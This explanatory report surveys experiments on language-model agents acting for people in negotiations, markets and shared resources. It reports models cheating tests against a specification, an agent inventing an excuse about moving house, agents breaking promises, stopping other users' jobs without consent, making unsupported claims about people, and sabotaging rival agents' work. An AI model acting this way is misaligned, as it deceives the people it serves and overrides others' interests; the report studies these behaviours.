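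Clearer instructions can greatly change how agents behave. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models did programming work in which passing the tests meant violating the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five cheated in 88% of their runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating whether the specification or the tests took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. The five models that had cheated could evidently follow the specification, but had resolved an ambiguity in favour of what was being measured. A tenant's request for a low bill alongside a building's general rule about fair use could create the same kind of ambiguity.

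Models have also made their own excuses. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to complete a task, keep a confidence and be honest. In one case, two people had privately refused to work with a third. In its written reasoning, an agent first noted that calling one of them well suited to a different task would contradict what that person had said, but then concluded that the claim was truthful. If a principal sets a vague goal and the agent explains away the problem, the resulting decision can harm the group even though neither of them described it as wrong.

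A single compliance figure for language models would be misleading in any year, because new models do not always behave better than older ones and a model's conduct can change with the game. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), about models running a simulated business, describes Claude Opus 4.8 as better behaved than earlier models and Claude Fable 5 as a step back. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often models broke public promises when doing so benefited the model and hurt the group. With four players, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash was zero in most settings but 82% in one.

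### Same goal, different instructions

The principals in the cheating experiments wanted different things, so we can't easily separate what they wanted from how well they expressed it. Imas, Lee and Misra dealt with this in *Agentic Interactions* by giving everyone the same goal.

Participants wrote a playbook for an AI agent that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry against other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The bonus was the average gain from the two roles, divided by 1,000, so a participant whose agents split the $4,000 evenly in both roles earned $2. If the agents failed to agree, both sides got nothing.

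Although the agents negotiated over the same car with the same information and the same aim, their results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person, according to *Agentic Interactions* (2026). The results clustered at an even split and at zero. Pairing each agent with many opponents showed that the differences depended on who had written the agent's instructions. The writers' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. Some of these effects were the reverse of those in human negotiations.

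The characteristics must have affected the results through the text of the instructions, and a numerical representation of that text explained 63% of the variation. Such a representation contains far more detail than a questionnaire, so it would fit the results more closely in any case. Still, much of the variation between agents evidently came from the instructions, and using better models made little difference.

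Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. In this game, when the agents reached a deal, a better prompt moved money from one prompt writer to another. In a collective-risk dilemma, one clumsy prompt could make the whole group miss its target, as small errors did when principals filled in rule tables.

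Practice also doesn't help much if principals are wrong about what works on other people's agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people from around the world refined prompts for negotiating agents. Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would win, Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, but cold and ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. These entrants had said what they meant and their agents carried it out, but the instructions failed because of how the other agents responded.

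### Showing instead of telling

An agent could avoid the problem of bad prompts by learning from its principal's past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with choices between lotteries. Their 267 participants made 13 choices, wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another from the prompt.

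Predictions from past choices were 74% correct and those from prompts 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were as informative as the average prompt. Prompts written by an AI did as well as the full set of choices, so prompts can contain the information, but people have trouble putting it there. Results were similar with GPT-5.4, except that Claude was more likely to follow the prompt when the prompt and the choices conflicted. Delegates built on different models might therefore behave differently for two tenants with the same habits and instructions.

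Participants also had to choose which source of information their agent would use, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. Letting people choose how to instruct a delegate may therefore do little to improve the match.

Lotteries affect only the person choosing. In a group, learning from past behaviour has a further drawback, because people's choices depend on what others were doing at the time. A tenant may have used a lot of power last winter because everyone else did. A delegate that copies the habit could keep using a lot even when the neighbours are trying to use less.

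### Few experiments put written prompts into a social dilemma

Very few studies have had people write instructions for language-model agents in a social dilemma. The closest is a research programme by Terrucha and Köbis, and RC Trust has announced its early results. The programme compares playing in person with compulsory and optional delegation, and people instruct their agents through rules, goals, training examples or written prompts. The results announced so far don't separate these four interfaces, so they can't show whether groups do worse with goals or prompts than with rules. The games are also simpler than a fund that several people pay into over many rounds.

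Other studies address related questions. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish attitudes and found evidence that it could turn them into behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the researchers wrote those descriptions, which are more explicit about other people than most requests would be. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three, sometimes through a delegate they couldn't overrule, but the researchers designed the delegate. Jiang and Ye (2026), in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, registered a trial that records people's prompts in a public goods game, though the AI only advises them. Hua and Innes (2026), in *AI as an Agent*, registered a trial in which ChatGPT 5 acts for one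 of two people.

An experiment on the shared battery could borrow a step from Köbis and colleagues. After writing a prompt, each principal would state what they wanted the delegate to do in particular cases, such as when the reserve is low and two neighbours are still drawing on it. The researchers could then compare these answers with what the delegate did. The answers would distinguish a principal who wanted to free-ride from one who forgot to mention the neighbours, even if both wrote the same prompt.

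## Trials of language-model agents that trade and buy for people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran two trials in which language-model agents traded real belongings on behalf of its employees. In the first, it tested what happens when some people's agents run on a better model than others'. In the second, it checked how well the agents represented the employees by separately asking the employees what they wanted.

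People let software trade for them long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory ran a six-hour market in which agents bought and sold for about 200 participants. With language models, a person can now explain in conversation what they want, and the agents can haggle in ordinary language.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first trial, held in December 2025 with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

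The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a workplace chat channel, where a program gave them turns at random. Their owners couldn't approve or stop a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same employees. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, and all its agents used Opus, so nobody lost real money by having a weaker agent. The employees didn't learn which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

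Participants were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents' mistakes came largely from filling gaps in what they knew, a stage at which agents can depart from people's intentions, as the previous section showed. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a slow reply by claiming to have just moved into a new place.

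### What the better model was worth

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, it could estimate what a participant gained by having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
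| Price received as a seller, using all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, using all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so differences of two or three dollars are fairly large. The real market had 186 deals, an average of 5.4 per person counting both purchases and sales. Someone who made that many deals through Haiku would have lost roughly $14 through worse prices.

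Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated advantage of an Opus buyer, perhaps because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The estimates in the table are more reliable because they compare prices for the same items, but they cover only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the estimates could overstate how well they haggled.

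Opus agents made more deals per person, but they may have won deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, so the difference doesn't show that better agents create more trade. The four markets produced 782 deals in all. The real market had 186, and the other three averaged about 199, although two of them included Haiku agents. These totals show no sign that weaker agents reduced the total amount of trade.

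### How gains can move without anyone noticing

In one market, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30, and the buyer would have paid up to $70. (These two limits are made up.)

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $8 | $32 | $40 |
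| $65 | $35 | $5 | $40 |

The choice of agent moved $27 from one colleague to the other. Both still gain from the trade at either price, so neither has an obvious reason to complain. Their combined gain is also the same, so someone who checked only the market's overall performance would see no difference. Anthropic could see the shift because it ran the market more than once, which people who send agents into an ordinary market can't do.

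The survey results fit this explanation. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Satisfaction with deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also ranked the markets by what their agents had bought and sold for them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this for individual deals, but there are too few rankings to confirm it. The 95% interval for the share who preferred Opus runs from about 41% to 78%, so a larger trial might have found a clear majority for Opus. People may also have cared more about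 which goods they ended up with than about a few dollars.

These losses would tend to even out if everyone had an equal chance of getting the better agent each time, but they would add up if the same people always had weaker agents, for example because they couldn't afford better ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names greater inequality as one risk of markets run by agents, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Some auctions make haggling skill irrelevant. If bids are sealed and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an agent does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to the person it represents, though it still has to know that value.

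### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, since they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted a tougher approach. One told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After allowing for asking prices, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers, if anything, paid slightly more than other buyers. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions. When one participant asked his agent to act as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it did so throughout.

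Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that the instructions people wrote explained much of the variation when agents haggled over a car. Anthropic acknowledges the tension, but the two trials may have measured different things. Imas and colleagues compared people's full instructions, whereas Anthropic classified each interview only by whether the person had asked the agent to be aggressive. The prices people named were also instructions, and may have mattered more than the tone they requested. The evidence from Project Deal is therefore that asking an agent to be tough gains little, but other instructions may still matter.

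### What an agent learns from a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes the second trial, which directly measured how well agents understood what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals with one another on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

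Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's by checking whether both put the same book higher in each of the 45 possible pairs. They agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27, while random guessing would match on about half. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. No agent could be expected to reach 100%, because people might not rank ten books in the same order twice.

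A rough calculation shows how far 61% would get someone. Suppose that people's liking for books and the agents' estimates of it both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ between them. The share of pairs on which they agree is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

For 61% agreement, ρ is about 0.34. A person free to choose any of the ten books would do better on average than a random pick. An agent that took the book it ranked highest would achieve only about 34% of that improvement, even if nobody else wanted the book and the agent didn't have to negotiate.

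Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. This matters for a group because when one agent haggles better than another over a price, most of one person's loss is someone else's gain. But if agents misjudge what their owners like, two people can end up swapping books that each would have preferred to keep, which leaves both worse off.

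Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. An agent with a better model may therefore get its owner a larger share of what is available without solving the market's main problem. Asking people better questions at the start might do more than a better model to help them get books they like.

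### Agents that spend more for wealthier users

The personal information that makes an agent useful can also lead it to act against the user's interests. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found this problem, which they call "adversarial delegation", when they tested 13 models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science.

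The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these had two possible values, and the 32 users covered every combination. For each kind of purchase, every user made the same requests and the agents searched the same list of 200 options. The researchers then compared the average price of the five options an agent recommended to the 16 wealthy users with the average for the 16 poorer ones.

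Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest overall effect, with a gap between wealthy and poorer users of $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Personal information raised the prices of options recommended to wealthy users more than it lowered them for poorer users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with this information recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones.

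A wealthy traveller might well prefer a better seat, so these gaps alone don't prove that the agents served anyone badly. A gap is harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the older models, recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Opus 4.8 ($20). The models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

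Setting a maximum price, such as $200 for a flight, nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" based on what it thinks the user can comfortably afford, and a specific limit leaves less room for interpretation.

### What privacy controls changed

The researchers also restricted what the agents could see. In some tests, they blocked one part of the user's profile. In others, they replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails and limited how many the agent could open. The table shows the gap in average recommended fares between wealthy and poorer users.

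| Model | Whole profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Two emails | All ten emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $13 | $5 |

Blocking the financial details almost eliminated the gap, but this result overstates how well privacy controls would work in practice. Every wealthy user had a poorer counterpart who was identical in the other four respects. Once the researchers hid the finances, an agent saw the same profile for both and had no basis for treating them differently. Real people's jobs and neighbourhoods are good clues to their wealth, so an agent could often guess what a blocked field contained.

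Blocking employment widened the gap in flight prices for 12 of the 13 models. For insurance, it raised GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The agents may have given more weight to finances when they had less other information. The email results are consistent with this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about money in 97% of trials, and the gap was nearly twice as large as when it could read the whole inbox. When the models saw only the subject lines, none showed a significant gap.

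The users and catalogues were artificial, and the researchers didn't measure how satisfied anyone would have been. Still, the same tendency appeared in models from four developers, so choosing a different company's agent may not avoid it. The tendency doesn't always favour poorer users. The agents tended to recommend higher-ranked doctoral programmes to wealthy users and fully funded ones to poorer users, who may have missed good options without knowing it. If users shared a budget, as in some of the next section's simulations, an expensive recommendation for one would leave less for the others.

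### From exchange to a shared resource

In Project Deal and Project Swap, unlike in most of the laboratory games, people had their own reasons for wanting particular goods, and they took the goods home. The reruns also let Anthropic separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its owner. But the participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. In Project Deal they were spending $100 that the company had given them, mostly on cheap things, and many wanted to stay on good terms with their colleagues.

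Less friendly users can expose weaknesses that such a market wouldn't. Journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom persuaded an AI agent running a shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

A market also differs from a shared resource because people can refuse a trade. An agent selling a bike can turn down a low offer, which limits how much a better negotiator can take from its owner, but a tenant's agent can't stop a neighbour from draining the shared battery. Neither of Anthropic's trials tested whether agents would hold back for the sake of people outside a deal.

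However, if agents negotiated over who should contribute to a common fund, differences in their skill could matter in much the same way as they did in Project Deal. In the six-player collective-risk dilemma, one member's agent might bargain its share down from 20 units to 5, so that the other five have to pay 23 each to reach the target. That member would keep 35 units and the others 17 each. The others could see that one member had paid less, but not whether that member had meant to take advantage of them or just had a better agent.

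## Simulations of language-model agents that share a resource

The employees in Anthropic's trials told their agents what they wanted. In a simulation, researchers write the requests themselves, or give the agents only the rules of a game, and see what happens to a shared resource. They can learn from this how an agent behaves by default when its instructions don't mention the group, though not what real principals would ask for. Ordinary requests often don't mention the group, as when a tenant asks for a warm flat and a low bill.

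An early example is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the fish that remain then double, up to the lake's capacity. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, forever. If each agent takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, too few for a third catch of 60.

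Most models available at the time exhausted the resource. Even the best one sustained it to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to one another, and better when a prompt told them what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues attributed the failures largely to the agents' poor grasp of long-term consequences. This fits the summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that the smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions.

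Models of 2026 have no trouble with this arithmetic, but they can still overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

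### One agent for everyone or one agent each

A building can let one system manage its shared battery or give each tenant an agent to act for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares these two arrangements in four simulated settings, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of AI usage, and each has an agent with a list of jobs to run. In one case the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units in which providers meter text), but the allowance was 100 million. In the second, four programmers each want a fix included in a software release, but the shared test machines can't check every fix before the deadline. In the third, a clinic is fully booked, so an agent that finds room for an urgent patient has to rebook someone else's routine appointment. In the fourth,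 a group orders food or books lodging together, and one member has a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

The table gives the results for two Claude models. The agents that each served one person could message one another. For the computing allowance and the release, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing out. For the group order, it is how often the final order or booking met the special request.

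| Shared resource | One agent for everyone: Opus 5 | One agent for everyone: Sonnet 5 | One agent each: Opus 5 | One agent each: Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance | 64% | 32% | 30% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 93% | 81% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| Group order or booking | 88% | 75% | 44% | 37% |

Separate agents did worse in every setting, losing from about a tenth to more than half of the score. When the agents couldn't send messages, they achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value from the computing allowance and rarely respected the special request.

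Some of the loss comes from splitting information among agents. In half of the clinic scenarios, all the facts about a patient's urgency arrived in one call, and in the other half they arrived over several calls, often to different agents. With GPT-5.6-sol, separate agents scored 93% when the facts arrived in one call and 57% when they arrived over several. The single agent scored 97% and 93%. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it divided the facts about a decision among four agents. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option, but groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose it about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%.

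Missing information explained only some of the failures, however. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Often that agent had booked the patient for a later day because it would not displace a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

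More communication didn't always help. In the clinic runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message one another (81%) than when they could (70%). Agents that couldn't message could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of what they needed.

### Stalling, overriding and unsupported claims

The agents sharing the computing allowance often did nothing. The share that took some action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. The larger groups also had different jobs and budgets, so group size may not account for the entire drop.

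The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the agents had removed less valuable work. A researcher who measured only the group's total output would count this as an improvement, even though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk would probably disagree.

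In the group orders, agents made changes that went against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. They also made claims about people that were unsupported by anything they had seen, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Claude models judged whether an agent had consent and whether a claim had support, and the researchers didn't check those judgments against human ones. The exact rates and the comparison between Claude and its competitors on consent are therefore uncertain.

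Part of the failure in group orders came from the messaging system. The request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%, because it could place the order before a waiting message appeared. The agent respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had read it, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't. Indifference towards other users therefore can't explain all of these failures, but reading the request wasn't enough to ensure that the agent respected it.

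Conflict can be much more severe when users want incompatible things. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on the same machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began sabotaging each other's work, disabling accounts and running programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had locked the others out first. How an agent treats other people's agents by default can evidently differ a great deal between models from the same company.

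### Which fixes worked where

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly with the two Claude models.

| Setting | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance | Add a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and tell it to rank work by value | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of four and eight, but not 16 |
| Software release | Add a lead, tell all agents the release manager's priorities, and drop the least important fix at the start | 97% of the possible value with both models |
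| Clinic calendar | Tell agents to book urgent patients the same day, use facts that relatives supply, and book before the call ends | 95% success with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5 |
| Group order or booking | Block the order until the agent placing it has read its messages | Rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs |

Rerunning the failed group orders rescued 46% and 30% of them, so only the rescues beyond those rates can be attributed to the block. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than a rerun. In the hardest release scenario, having a lead without further guidance cut the value from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. The agents there lacked an agreed order of priority. They already had notes instructing them to complete the most valuable set of fixes, yet across the release scenarios the order in which they finished matched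 the order of value for less than half of the pairs.

House rules had a limited effect on the group orders. A list of rules that included not touching another person's items without permission raised the rate at which agents respected the request from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Overrides still occurred in most runs. A platform can enforce a requirement that an agent read its messages, but a rule about courtesy depends on the agent following it.

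Several repaired teams outscored the single agent, but that doesn't show that separate agents are better. In the release setting, for instance, nobody gave the single agent the manager's priorities, and it might have improved with them too. The fixes also require someone with authority over the whole group. A clinic can write rules for every agent that books through it, but neighbours whose agents come from different companies may have nobody who can set rules for all of them.

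A single agent can also be unfair to some of the people it serves. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that most existing systems implicitly aim to satisfy one dominant user. A system that serves a whole building could likewise favour the tenant who gives the most forceful instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the settings, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running every scenario once with separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which helps explain why many researchers still study simple games.

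### Public goods games with conflicting results

Results from public goods games conflict. The agents' contributions in these games should show more clearly how they treat a group, because the agents can't miss messages and don't have to move appointments.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Every round, the agents chose between a group in which they could pay to reward or punish one another and a group in which they couldn't. The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

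| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

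People in the experiment on which the game was modelled contributed 18.3 on average. The researchers conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. The o1 models free-rode far more than the ordinary ones, but they also differ from those models in other ways. The three o3-mini rows, where only the effort changes, support the conclusion less clearly. With more effort, the agents contributed more but earned less. At high effort they earned 37 tokens a round, below the 40 that each would get if nobody contributed. Punishment may be part of the reason, since each token spent on it destroys three of someone else's. All these models are long out of date, so the table is no guide to how reasoning models behave now.

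Studies also disagree about how contributions change over the course of a game. People usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then gradually give less. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Contributions started at about 55% of each agent's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes stayed level or rose.

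Results differ on whether agents stop cooperating when they know the game is about to end. Teo's agents didn't cut their contributions even when the instructions identified the last round. But in a benchmark by Affonso, which Teo describes, 25 models played 38 games and stopped cooperating in the final round. Cooperation rates in that benchmark differed 48-fold between models, so a tenant would need to know how a particular model behaves in a situation similar to the building's.

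In the games that Hu and colleagues ran, showing every agent's contribution instead of only the group's average cancelled the decline in contributions. Including one agent among the ten that always gave everything had the same effect, and with two such agents contributions rose. However, the other agents took some advantage of this generosity by giving less relative to what they expected from the group. When the researchers then put them in a new game with strangers, having played with generous agents made no significant difference. A company that added a few generous delegates to a building might therefore have to keep them there for the benefit to last.

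Details that should be irrelevant can also change how agents behave. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This changed how often the agents cooperated, even though it left their incentives the same. The researchers also ran the games in English and Vietnamese, and the language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and newer models may be more consistent. If they aren't, two neighbours who make the same request in different languages could get delegates that treat the battery differently.

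### Groups that resemble people, members that don't

A designer could avoid many of these surprises by testing delegates on simulated neighbours, as long as the simulated neighbours behaved like real ones. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using a large experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The researchers ran nine openly available models in the same network with the same payoffs, then compared the closest match, a version of Llama 4, with the human players in detail.

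Cooperation fell quickly and then levelled off, as among people. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, and the standard deviation between players. In a regular network everyone has the same number of neighbours, while in an irregular one some have many more than others.

| Network | People: average | People: standard deviation | Agents: average | Agents: standard deviation |
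|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
| Regular, neighbours change each round | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| Irregular, neighbours change each round | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

The agents' averages are fairly close to people's, but some agreement was expected because the researchers had chosen the model for its close average. In three of the four cases, individual agents differed much less from one another than people did. The agents also adjusted differently from people to their neighbours' previous choices. Giving the agents different personas made little difference. Replacing a fifth of them with players that chose at random brought some figures closer to the human ones but did not correct how the remaining agents responded.

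When a group has a target to reach, these differences matter more than the average. A human group may contain a few people who never contribute and a few who will make up the shortfall, while a simulated group with the same average might consist of six members who all contribute a moderate amount. A delegate that works well in the simulated group may never have been tested with a free-rider, and its designer couldn't tell this from the average.

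### When many delegates make the same mistake

The lack of variety among agents is also a problem in real groups if many members use the same model. In one of Anthropic's examples, 18 of 30 agents that began building a game together independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents that could talk to one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment.

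Whether shared mistakes make a group more likely to miss its target depends on how many missing contributions the group can tolerate. Suppose six people each send a delegate to contribute to a fund, and each delegate has a 10% chance of misreading the task and paying nothing. The table shows the chance that the group misses its target when the delegates err independently, when all six run on one model and either all err or none do, and when three run on one model and three on another, with each model failing independently.

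| Failed delegates the group can cover for | Six independent delegates | Two models, three delegates each | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 19% | 10% |
| One | 11% | 19% | 10% |
| Two | 1.6% | 19% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A group that can't cover for any failed delegate is better off if its delegates all fail together, because it then fails only 10% of the time. If it can cover for two failures, it is far safer with delegates that fail independently. Using a second model helps only if the group can survive losing all the delegates that run on one model. Otherwise, a failure of either model makes the group fail.

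The same reasoning applies to small errors, such as paying slightly too little. If each of *n* members' contributions has a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*, the group's total has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

In this example, an equal share is 20 units per member, and everyone aims for 23.2 to leave a margin, with a standard deviation of 5. If the totals are normally distributed, the chance of missing the target is as follows.

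| Correlation between errors | Four members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 0.2 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 18% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |

A large group is very safe when errors are independent, but even a modest correlation between them removes most of that protection. A company that tested its delegate in one household at a time would measure *s* but not *r*, and could badly underestimate the risk to a large building.

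These probabilities and correlations are made up because Anthropic's examples don't include a measured correlation. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model. Their principals' instructions will also differ. But delegates in one building would see the same weather forecast and falling reserve, and might all respond at once, as the four compensating agents did to one shortfall. If they share a flaw, the company that makes them can correct it everywhere with one update, though a faulty update would reach every flat just as quickly.

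## Deployed systems: prices, roads, markets and power

Outside the laboratory, people and firms already rely on software for many decisions that affect others. The table summarises five cases.

| Case | Who delegated | What the software pursued | Who bore the effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
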